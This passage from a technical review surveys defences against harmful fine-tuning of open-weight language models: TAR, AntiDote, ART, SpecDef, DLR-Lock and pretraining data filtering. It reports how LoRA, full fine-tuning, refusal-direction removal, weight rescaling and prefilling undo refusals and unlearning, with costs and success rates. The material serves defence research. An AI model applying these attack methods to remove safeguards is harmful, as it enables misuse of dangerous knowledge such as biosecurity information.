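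Qi, Wei and colleagues suspect that TAR works largely by making the first steps of later training unstable, and they found that it fails when training stays stable. This might explain why LoRA succeeds against TAR, because a LoRA initially adds nothing to the weights and its early steps may be too small to trigger the instability. Nobody appears to have tested that explanation.

Tamirisa and colleagues think that developers could fix such gaps by adding the missing attacks to the training. They had already done this when a two-stage attack broke an early version of TAR. After they trained against a version of that attack, the biosecurity score the attack could restore fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. But this fix only works for attacks the developer knows about before releasing the model.

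In *AntiDote* (2026), Sanyal, Ray and Mandal train a model to resist LoRA attacks generated by a second, smaller network. This network takes the model's activations on a harmful request as input and produces a LoRA meant to make the model comply. The model is then trained to prefer refusing even with that LoRA attached, and training alternates between the two networks. Producing a LoRA in one pass takes much less compute than running a simulated fine-tuning attack. To preserve the model's usefulness, they separately train it on harmless tasks with the hostile LoRA removed.

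AntiDote's developers fine-tuned ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on data that was 20% harmful. Llama-3.1-8B then gave harmful answers 5.9% of the time with AntiDote, compared with 38.1% after ordinary safety training and 28.5% with TAR. Booster also did well in this test, at 8.8%, but it failed against TamperBench's full-strength attacks, so AntiDote could fail against them too. The main results also don't separate full fine-tuning from LoRA, so it remains unclear whether a defence trained only against LoRA attacks holds against full fine-tuning. It may not, because full fine-tuning can change the weights in many more directions.

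Any defence for open-weight models has to cover LoRA, because it is nearly as effective for an attacker as full fine-tuning. Across the 21 models in TamperBench, the worst harmfulness score averaged 0.81 for harmful LoRA training and 0.82 for harmful full fine-tuning.

### Tampering without training

A defence against fine-tuning may do nothing about other ways of undoing refusals. Kuo and colleagues tested two methods that require no training on models protected by TAR and SEAM. One removes a refusal direction with a small edit to the weights, and the other writes the beginning of the model's answer. Writing the beginning of the answer had only a modest effect on the 8-billion-parameter models, but removing a direction was often highly effective. On one set of harmful requests, removing a direction raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR.

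These figures are for a persistent attacker, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of up to 96 differently edited models answered it. With a single edit chosen in advance, the figures were 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. TAR's lower figure may not mean that it resists editing better, because its results varied widely. In a second experiment with the same base model and the same source of requests, TAR's figure was 83%, and for another set of requests the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what should be the same test. Kuo and colleagues also trained a weaker version of TAR, with simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64.

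The proposed remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), applies TAR's idea to this kind of edit. Each round of training removes a refusal direction at every layer in turn, finds the layer where this does the most damage, and adjusts the weights so that the edited model assigns lower probability to harmful answers. A second loss keeps the unedited model fluent at refusing. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer in the second experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

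| Defence | After fine-tuning | After removing a refusal direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 | 87.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART made the model more resistant to the edit used in its training, but not to fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR gave some protection against both, but the model still answered 43% of harmful requests after one kind of attack and 67% after the other. On a small Gemma model, ART reduced the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%.

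*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar failures in three other models, including a small Llama with a self-destructing safeguard and a model whose developers built safety into its pre-training. It recommends testing every open-weight model before release against changes to its prompts, activations and weights. Kuo and colleagues blame the failures they found on the harmful knowledge that these defences leave in the model.

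### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to include attacks of different kinds and report the worst result as well as the average. Qi, Wei and colleagues criticised TAR's headline figure because only two of the 28 attacks in the version they examined used LoRA, so the attacks that worked best hardly affected the average. For example, if 24 attacks fail completely and leave the score at 25%, while two LoRA attacks restore it to 68% and 62%, the average is 28%. That looks like near-perfect protection, even though anyone who uses LoRA can break the defence.

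Testers also need to tune the attacks to each model, as TamperBench does, and repeat them with different random seeds. Ideally, they would design attacks for the specific defence, since a real attacker can read the paper describing it. Developers should also be able to tune their defences, because a method that fails with its default settings may work with better ones. Qi, Wei and colleagues also recommend using more than one measure of safety, so that a model can't pass just because it answers badly in one format.

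General ability needs two separate checks. A loss before tampering hurts honest users, while a loss during an attack may be exactly what the developer wanted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, combine everything in one number:

score = ∫ safety(t) · capability(t) dt

where t is the progress of a fine-tuning attack, safety is the share of dangerous questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on general tests. The advantage over a simple before-and-after comparison is that a model that holds out for 400 steps scores higher than one that fails after 50. TAR came last of 11 models with 0.145, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama of the same size.

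That ranking is partly unfair to TAR, because the formula penalises a defence for ruining the attacker's model. But TamperBench found that the TAR model had already lost much of its ability before any attack, so a fairer formula would probably still rank it low. During the attacks, the model got only about 8% of the dangerous questions right, while guessing would get about 25%. It may often have failed to give a valid answer, which would make it look safer than a model that answered at random.

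A claim of resistance should also state how much attacker effort it covers. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare this to the rating of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 safe must withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, but nobody assumes it is impossible to open. For language models, the usual measure is the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard survives. According to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, refusal training survives a few steps and TAR survives hundreds on an 8-billion-parameter model. Casper and colleagues found that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

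Training steps are a poor unit for measuring an attack, because the amount of text processed in each step can vary greatly. The standard attacks used by Tamirisa and colleagues and by Dahlgren and Muhamed both last 500 steps, but the first usually processes 32,000 pieces of text and the second 4,000. Computing time or money would be easier to compare. Either measure should also account for failed attempts and the skill needed to find an attack that works. That skill is becoming easier to obtain as AI models get better at helping with the engineering.

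## Can harmful fine-tuning be provably slowed?

A developer can rewrite a model's weights so that its answers stay the same but ordinary fine-tuning breaks it within a few steps. However, someone who knows how the rewriting works can undo it with moderate effort. Both findings come from *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The evidence for TAR and similar defences comes from tests, whereas this work starts from the mathematics of how fast training approaches a solution, known as the convergence rate. The strategy is therefore called convergence-rate control.

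### Why sharp curvature forces small steps

Training moves the weights downhill on the loss:

new weights = old weights − η · gradient

The gradient is the slope of the loss, and η is the step size. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a large step overshoots the minimum and lands at a higher loss on the other side, and the next step overshoots even further. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature L, this happens once η exceeds 2/L.

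A model with two weights shows how a developer could exploit this. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and for an input of 1 it should output 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 gives zero loss, and the largest curvature there is a² + b². At a = b = 1 the curvature is 2 and the largest stable step is 1. At a = 10 and b = 0.1 the model's outputs are unchanged, but any change to b has ten times the effect because it is multiplied by a. The curvature is now about 100, so the largest stable step is about 0.02.

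Replacing the first pair with the second is a reparameterisation. This kind of reparameterisation weakened IMMA's protection of image models, but here the developer uses it to protect the model.

Smaller steps don't necessarily make training slower. One small step is enough to make the rescaled model output 1.1, because the slope along b is also ten times steeper. The delay comes from other weights that share the step size. Suppose the model has a third weight c, which starts at 0 and has its own loss, ½(c − 1)². With η = 1/L, the error in c halves at every step before the rescaling and falls below 1% in seven steps. After the rescaling, it shrinks by only 1% per step, so reaching the same level takes about 460 steps. A few sharp directions can therefore slow training in all the others.

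### What the mathematics guarantees

For a smooth loss, gradient descent with η = 1/L reaches a nearly flat point within

k = L² · ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖² / ε²

steps. Here θ₀ is the released weights, θ\* is a solution, ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖ is the distance between them, and ε is the slope that counts as nearly flat. L is the fastest rate at which the slope can change, which is at least as large as the largest curvature. If the loss is also convex, like a bowl, a faster method devised by Yurii Nesterov needs

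k = √(2L · ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖² / ε) − 1

steps, where ε is now the loss that remains above the minimum. Fifty times more curvature multiplies the first figure by 2,500 but the second by only about 7.

Both formulas give upper bounds on the number of steps training needs, so they can't prove that training will be slow. Raising L raises these bounds, but a particular run may still finish early, as the two-weight model did. Nesterov's rate is the best possible for the hardest convex losses, but a fine-tuning loss may not be one of them.

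Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, make the same objection to a related framework. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, had tied resistance to the condition number κ, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. Nguyen and colleagues derive a true lower limit. When κ is above 2, for most stable step sizes,

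error after t steps ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3t) · initial error − G

where G grows with the squared gradients along the way. If the gradients are large, the right-hand side can fall below zero, and the limit no longer rules out fast training. The proof also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is not generally true of language models.

According to the step formulas, a developer can slow harmful fine-tuning by increasing distance or curvature. Rosati and colleagues expect little from distance, because pre-trained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, so curvature is the remaining option. They also reject trapping training in a bad solution, since such traps are rare, hard to find and easy to escape with some random noise.

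### How SpecDef raises the curvature

A large model has far too many weights for anyone to compute all its curvatures, but Rosati and colleagues show that the weight matrices alone give a lower limit. The full table of curvatures contains blocks of the form A · B · C, where B is one of the model's weight matrices. For such a block,

largest curvature ≥ s(A) · s₁(B) · s(C) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂

where s₁(B) is the largest singular value of B, meaning the strength of its strongest rank-one piece, and s(A) and s(C) are singular values of the other two factors. The cosines measure how well the main directions of neighbouring factors line up. If either cosine is zero, the limit is useless. Otherwise a developer can raise it as far as they like by raising s₁(B). In small random networks with s₁(B) set to 1,000, the formula guaranteed an average curvature of 309, and the true average was 580.

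SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, multiplies the largest singular values of selected matrices by a chosen factor. It then adds a matrix next to each one to cancel the effect, as 0.1 cancels 10 in the toy model. In the main language tests, it changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices. The method needs no harmful examples or simulated attacks. Rewriting ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds.

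The goal is to leave an attacker with no usable step size. Training steps below a certain size achieve nothing in practice, so the goal is met if the largest stable step is smaller than that.

### How long earlier defences lasted

Rosati and colleagues first tested existing defences and unlearning methods on Llama models with 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on biosecurity questions and tested it on 255 others from WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge close to dangerous subjects. They tried five training settings and stopped each run once the model scored above 60% or reached 510 training steps. The table shows the fastest setting for each model, averaged over three runs.

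| Model | Accuracy before training (%) | Steps to pass 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 48.2 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 20.4 | 20 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 25.9 | 23 |
| Circuit breakers | 25.1 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | 30 |
| SimNPO (unlearning) | 33.7 | 30 |
| NPO (unlearning) | 28.2 | 40 |
| NPO-SAM (unlearning) | 27.5 | 43 |
| GradDiff (unlearning) | 22.7 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0 | 66 |

TAR's protection lasted longest, but it was still gone in well under a hundred steps. The results depended heavily on the setting. At the gentlest setting, seven of the nine protected models were still below 60% after 510 steps, so a tester who tried only that setting would have thought the protections worked.

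The undefended model scored 48.2% before training, so a defended model has to do more than recover what the defence suppressed to pass the 60% threshold. Some of the training makes any model better at these questions. The table is therefore more useful for comparing defences than for judging how long it takes to recover suppressed knowledge.

### SpecDef's own results

The researchers applied SpecDef, with a multiplier of 10,000, to the model after ELM unlearning. Every run at all five settings broke the model within ten steps. They counted a model as broken once its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. They treat this as a success for the defence, but the theory is about slow training, and the experiments mostly show training that breaks the model.

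Protecting refusals took a larger multiplier. With a multiplier of 10,000, some runs survived in most settings, and it took a multiplier of a million to break all of them. A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because it makes the gradients steeper without making training unstable.

A natural countermeasure is a training method that estimates the curvature and adjusts its steps accordingly. Rosati and colleagues tried three such methods. The most successful got past weak versions of SpecDef, but when SpecDef used a multiplier of 100,000, the model broke in every run. They attribute this to SpecDef also making the curvature change quickly from place to place, so that even an exact measurement soon goes out of date.

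For images, they used a version of Stable Diffusion from which nudity had been erased and trained a LoRA to bring it back. The unprotected model then produced nudity in 119 of 205 test images on average, and the model with IMMA in 62. The model with SpecDef on all 48 targeted cross-attention matrices produced none.

That zero could be the result of the model's output collapsing. In a similar test with Van Gogh's style, the strongly protected models produced only black images after training, and a black image contains no nudity either. In the style test, a multiplier of 10,000 also failed to protect the model at the two smallest step sizes, and only multipliers of a million or more held at every step size tested. The theory would predict this, since high curvature rules out large steps but not small ones.

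### What SpecDef costs

SpecDef hardly affects a model that nobody fine-tunes. Even with a multiplier of a billion, scores on five benchmarks changed by at most one point. But adding the cancelling matrices throughout a model can double its size.

It also blocks harmless fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions can target particular kinds of data, but they haven't built one.

SpecDef may also harm people who never train anything. The researchers tried to defeat it by storing the weights at lower precision, but they report that this attack failed because it destroyed the model's numerical stability. Many honest users store weights this way so that a model fits on their hardware, and they would presumably end up with a broken model too.

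### The limit theorem

In the toy model, anyone who notices the imbalance between 10 and 0.1 can set both weights back to 1. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the known ways of rewriting weights without changing the outputs all follow simple patterns that an informed attacker can detect and reverse.

Rosati and colleagues prove a more general result. Let M be the largest singular value in any of the defended model's weight matrices. An attacker who knows about the defence can obtain a model with the same outputs whose largest singular value is only

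M^(1/k)

by making the model about k times larger. If M is a million, a model three times as large brings it down to 100, and one six times as large brings it down to 10. Once the value is low enough, training is fast again. The attacker's cost grows in proportion to k, but the developer has to multiply M many times over to force each increase in k.

In a test on a language model with 360 million parameters and SpecDef applied to all its layers, restoring fast training took about four times as many parameters for a multiplier of 100,000, six times for a million and ten times for ten million. In one of these cases, the model grew from 0.88 billion to 4.99 billion parameters, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The same growth would be expensive for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, though probably still far cheaper than pre-training one.

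A second theorem shows that if the inputs are bounded and the network's other components are reasonably smooth, as in standard designs, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. A developer therefore can't get around the first theorem by relying on other components for the curvature.

### Which defences the theorem covers

The theorem covers SpecDef and any other defence that relies on very high curvature. In the main text, the researchers apply it to every method that tries to maximise harmful training time, but their results in an appendix contradict this. Models protected by earlier methods, including TAR and RepNoise, had singular values close to the original model's. Those defences don't work by raising the curvature, so the theorem does not rule them out.

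These defences seem to work in nearly the opposite way: they make the harmful loss flat around the released weights, so each training step achieves little. This flatness is fragile. When Rosati and colleagues slightly increased the curvature of seven protected models, six passed 60% on the biosecurity questions within about 200 steps on average. Before this change, none had done so in 510 steps at the same setting. The seventh, TAR, reached 51% on average, and at least one of its runs broke the model.

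Nguyen and colleagues propose BECON, which flattens the harmful loss near the released weights and also raises its condition number. They report that it resists harmful fine-tuning well and preserves most of the model's general usefulness. The theorem covers only the part that relies on high curvature. The flattening might fail for the same reason as in the earlier defences, but that would need a direct test.

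### Accidents and adversaries

Rosati and colleagues recommend convergence-rate control only for settings where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, which they class as safety rather than security. In those settings, it could stop users from removing safeguards by accident. They expect it to deter deliberate attackers who have little skill or money, but not a state developing weapons.

The current version of SpecDef is poorly suited even to preventing accidents. It would have protected the refusals of the clinic's model by preventing the clinic from training it on medical conversations, so it suits only a developer who wants nobody to adapt the model.

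### What this means for adapters

The number of trained parameters does not appear in either step formula, so an adapter's small size alone does not make it easier or harder to stop. But the choice of which parameters to train can change the curvature. In the rescaled toy model, the curvature is 100 when only b is trained and 0.01 when only a is trained.

The same should be true of a large model. SpecDef leaves the outputs unchanged, so the loss keeps its shape along the weights of any matrix that SpecDef didn't change. Its theorem concerns the largest curvature over all the weights together, and an adapter may be affected by only part of that curvature. To stop adapters, a developer would probably have to apply SpecDef to every matrix an adapter could use, which is also the version that uses the most resources.

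The image results fit this reasoning. With a multiplier of 10,000, changing one randomly chosen matrix left nudity in 103 of 205 images and changing five left it in 83, while changing 25 or all 48 removed it.

For language models, the paper's LoRA evidence comes from gpt-oss-20b. A rank-8 LoRA took between 193 and 580 steps to undo the unprotected model's refusals, depending on the setting. SpecDef with a multiplier of 1,000 failed to prevent this, while a multiplier of 10,000 broke the model within ten steps in every run. The image tests used rank-4 LoRAs. Rosati and colleagues did not test rank-one LoRAs or adapters with a few hundred parameters, such as LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA. They also did not test reinforcement learning, where the smallest adapters do best. It is therefore unknown whether SpecDef would stop a 13-parameter adapter.

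### Making each training step more expensive

A developer can also avoid the limit theorem by making each training step more demanding, whatever the curvature. Running a model takes a single forward calculation, which can discard its intermediate results. Training also works backwards through the network, so it must store those results or compute them again. Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple use this difference in their method, DLR-Lock, which replaces one component of every layer with a chain of more than a hundred thin layers that computes nearly the same thing. The model stays about the same size, but training it takes much more memory or computation.

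Fine-tuning a locked Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to its best result took at least 6.4 times as much computation as getting the original model to the same result, and the locked model never matched the original's best. LoRA didn't avoid the extra computation, because the backward calculation still has to pass through the whole chain. The lock also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 40.3% to 36.8%, made the model somewhat slower, and increased the computation needed for harmless fine-tuning.

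A factor of 6.4 would deter few attackers, since it would raise the cost of the adapter that undid Llama 2's refusals from under $200 to under $1,300.

In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) build in the resistance during pre-training by concentrating what the model learns in a secret subset of its weights. Anyone who fine-tunes the model without knowing the subset disturbs it. They report that this preserves the model's performance and limits what unauthorised fine-tuning can achieve. Sakamoto and colleagues are not convinced, because the models with and without the secret subset both scored close to chance on some tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the method harmed performance.

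Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that converting a model locked with DLR-Lock back into an ordinary one takes about as much compute as locking it did. But only one person has to do this and publish the unlocked model, and everyone else can then train ordinary adapters on it with no more compute than they would have needed without the lock.

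## Does a model resist better if it never learned the dangerous material?

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data probably protects a model better than any safeguard added afterwards, at least when the danger lies in specialised knowledge. Anyone tampering with such a model has to teach it the missing facts, and a very small adapter can store almost no facts. Ordinary adapters can store many, however, and a test published in October 2026 casts doubt on how much of the measured resistance comes from the missing knowledge.

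### How much knowledge fits in an adapter?

The 13-number maths adapter holds 208 bits. That can be enough to bring out something the model already does, but it is too little to store a textbook chapter.

A parameter holds fewer bits of knowledge than it takes up in the file. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this by training models from scratch on invented biographies. They picked every birth date and employer at random, so they could calculate how many bits of information the facts contained. Models of many sizes and designs stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and one bit when each appeared 100 times.

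At two bits each, 13 parameters hold 26 bits, roughly enough to store one eight-digit number. A rank-8 LoRA for Qwen2.5-7B, with about 20 million parameters, would hold 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes.

Allen-Zhu and Li studied whole models, so applying their figure of two bits per parameter to adapters is an extrapolation. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, have since checked it on small models. They trained LoRAs to memorise sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict only if it has stored them. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a model with 2.2 million parameters, and 2.0 to 2.5 bits on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Two bits therefore looks about right, though they didn't test larger models.

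Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word. At that rate, the 40 million bits in the 20-million-parameter adapter could hold the knowledge in nearly 60 million words, or several hundred books. Specialised papers may well be denser, but an attacker could also train a larger adapter or the whole model. Capacity therefore rules out only the smallest adapters as a way to add dangerous knowledge. With anything bigger, the attacker is limited by good training material, skill and computing time.

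Storing facts reliably is harder than it looks from these totals. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught 8-billion-parameter models invented phone numbers and false facts, such as Paris being in Italy. At any rank, recall got worse as the list grew, and lower-rank adapters failed first. The form of the training material also mattered.

The type of training matters even more. Tan and colleagues hid random codes in an adapter's training data. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% in the eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code correctly and so was almost never rewarded. This seriously limits the tiniest adapters, which do best with reinforcement learning, because that method can strengthen answers the model already gives but can't teach it a fact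 it would practically never guess.

### Unlearned knowledge is often still there

Unlearning mainly trains a model to change its outputs, and a change in the layers near the output can be enough to achieve that. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's activations before and after unlearning. The activations stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones, so the model's internal encoding of the knowledge was largely intact.

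Supposedly forgotten facts can come back even if nobody changes the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered them by changing only the prompt. A model that no longer states a fact can also often work it out from related facts, as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out.

Fine-tuning on harmless text is a better test of whether unlearning removed the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain it. A model that had never seen the content should have nothing to recover. If the unlearned Llama models still held knowledge of biosecurity, that would also explain why they relearned it so quickly.

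### Training a model without the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used the same design for every model and trained each on 550 billion tokens, but filtered the data differently. The filtering was meant to remove knowledge closely related to biological threats while keeping the rest of biology.

Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on the unwanted subjects. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. They used a small classifier to choose which of the others to remove. Even when they used both stages throughout, building and running the filter added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

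The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The "weak" filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0% of the documents there. In a test, the word search alone caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless when the test included ordinary web pages.

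A model can answer many of the standard biosecurity questions correctly without the knowledge they are meant to test. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, and three other language models all picked the correct answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 and also used a second format, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would get 25% on either biosecurity test.

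| Training data | Biosecurity, multiple choice | Biosecurity, answers rated separately | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering barely reduced the models' general ability. In the multiple-choice format, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, so either some knowledge got through the filters or the remaining questions still contained shortcuts. In the second format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing.

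O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on papers about the filtered subjects for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly defeated circuit breakers, the defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful content, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This is the best evidence that those models really lacked the knowledge.

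Two of the four fine-tuning runs trained every weight and two trained a LoRA. The published curves average all four, so they don't show whether the filter worked as well against LoRA as against full fine-tuning.

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier tests, but an attacker could afford many more. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, or around $70 at $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be good training data, and note that the biosecurity papers and questions they used came from a project that cost over $200,000. That sum also paid for writing the questions, so the training material alone would cost less. Truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble because it takes rarer expertise, and nobody yet knows how much of it an attacker would need.

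A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, and combining them with filtering did best overall. But every defence the researchers tried failed when they fine-tuned the model and then included the summary in the prompt.

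O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who already has the right document may gain little from a model that reads it. This is less reassuring if the model is an agent that can find and combine hundreds of documents faster than a novice could. They also tried adding false information about the dangerous subjects to the training data, but this worked no better than filtering and often raised the models' scores.

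All of this evidence comes from fairly weak models that had never been trained as chatbots. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss, a much more capable model, made no clear difference to its biology scores. Casper and colleagues conclude that results may depend on how a developer filters the data, and complain that developers often don't publish how much they removed. Not all developers filter for specific dangers yet. Beam's developers removed personal data and sexual content but left filters tailored to individual harms for the future, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

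### Finer filters and active suppression

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only a few sentences are dangerous, and misses dangerous fragments in documents that look harmless. GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in English web pages, although OpenAI had tried to train it only on English. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

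The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size, which is encouraging for the use of filtering in larger models.

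In fine-tuning tests, which measure how much work it takes to put the knowledge back, Rathi and Radford found token filtering about ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method. The factor of 7,000 doesn't measure this.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine, but its results are far less encouraging. Glarou and Jaggi counted how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, a model trained on filtered documents needed only 0.10 million tokens. Adding unlearning raised this to 0.15 million, and a model trained with token filtering needed 0.23 million.

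These figures don't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering held up against 305 million tokens, because the two studies measured different things. A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. That is far too little to teach a model medicine, but it is probably enough to teach it how medical papers are written, which alone makes their next words easier to predict. Glarou and Jaggi's measure therefore seems to capture style and vocabulary as well as facts.

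Their own method, DETER, follows every 50 ordinary training steps with one that uses some of the removed documents to make the model *worse* at predicting medical text. The billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and it predicted general text almost as well as before. In a model a ninth of the size, the advantage was only threefold. But when they fine-tuned for longer, the model did about as well on medical questions as the token-filtered model.

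A developer can also let the model learn the unwanted subject in a removable part of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training that steers this knowledge into a dedicated set of parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training. In a model trained on Wikipedia, removing biology this way preserved more of the other knowledge than data filtering did for the same loss of biology knowledge.

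### Does missing information guarantee slow relearning?

The strongest challenge to *Deep Ignorance* is *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026). Its lead author also led the work on SpecDef, and the researchers applied a similar rewriting to O'Brien and colleagues' published models. They rescaled weights in the attention layers so that the changes cancelled out and the outputs stayed the same, then trained each model on biosecurity questions.

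| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on new questions (%) | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. The opposite rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights are arranged.

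That goes further than their evidence. They used one benchmark and 293 steps of plain gradient descent, and repeated each test three times with the examples in a different order. They also trained all the weights, so the result may not carry over to adapters. Many developers use training methods that adjust the step size for each weight, and these may respond differently to rescaling.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem. The 69.3% score is on questions the model had just trained on, so it partly measures memory. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, though with only 100 questions this gap could be chance. The test also drew on all 1,273 questions, including the 405 that O'Brien and colleagues had excluded as too easy to guess. Before training on any of these questions, the filtered model scored 39.9% on the full set. Fewer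 than 1,200 multiple-choice questions can't teach a model much virology, so some of the rise to 54.0% probably came from learning shortcuts for guessing the answers.

Still, the experiment shows that a difference in learning speed doesn't prove that knowledge is missing. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that other attacks might work better than theirs. A fairer test would repeat their 10,000-step runs on rescaled models and use only the 868 harder questions.

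Rosati and colleagues also prove that removing information can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. Their measure is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help you predict another. If a filter removes every harmful document, you can't learn anything from the finished weights about which particular documents it removed, so the mutual information between the weights and those documents is zero. Rescaling the weights keeps it at zero but can change how fast the model learns. Any guarantee based on mutual information alone must therefore hold for the fastest-learning version.

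That version can be very fast. Take a model with one weight, a, whose prediction is

prediction = a · x

where x is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is always x. With a = 0, the model outputs zero every time, which reveals nothing about the answer. Its loss is ½(a − 1)², and the slope at a = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and every prediction is then correct. A guarantee that covers this model can't promise more than one step of resistance.

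The proof is sound, but its example is easy to relearn because the input already contains the answer. A question about an obscure virus usually doesn't contain its answer, so the model has to get it from somewhere else. The proof also concerns the number of training steps, not how much data an attacker must collect, so it doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues' argument about data. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still be useful, but they object to treating it as a guarantee.

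Another of their experiments shows that a model that never learned a task doesn't always resist better than one that unlearned it. They trained a very small language model to tell world news from business news, then made it unlearn the difference. The unlearned model took 252 steps on average to relearn the task, while a version that had never been trained on it took only 75. In one run, rescaling cut the unlearned model's relearning from 280 steps to 25. Sorting news stories takes general language ability, which the model had from pre-training, and hardly any specialised facts.

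### Which dangers filtering suits

Filtering training data works best against precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. Casper and colleagues judge that it can provide lasting safeguards when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets simple tendencies such as abusive language or willingness to answer harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues likewise find it more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

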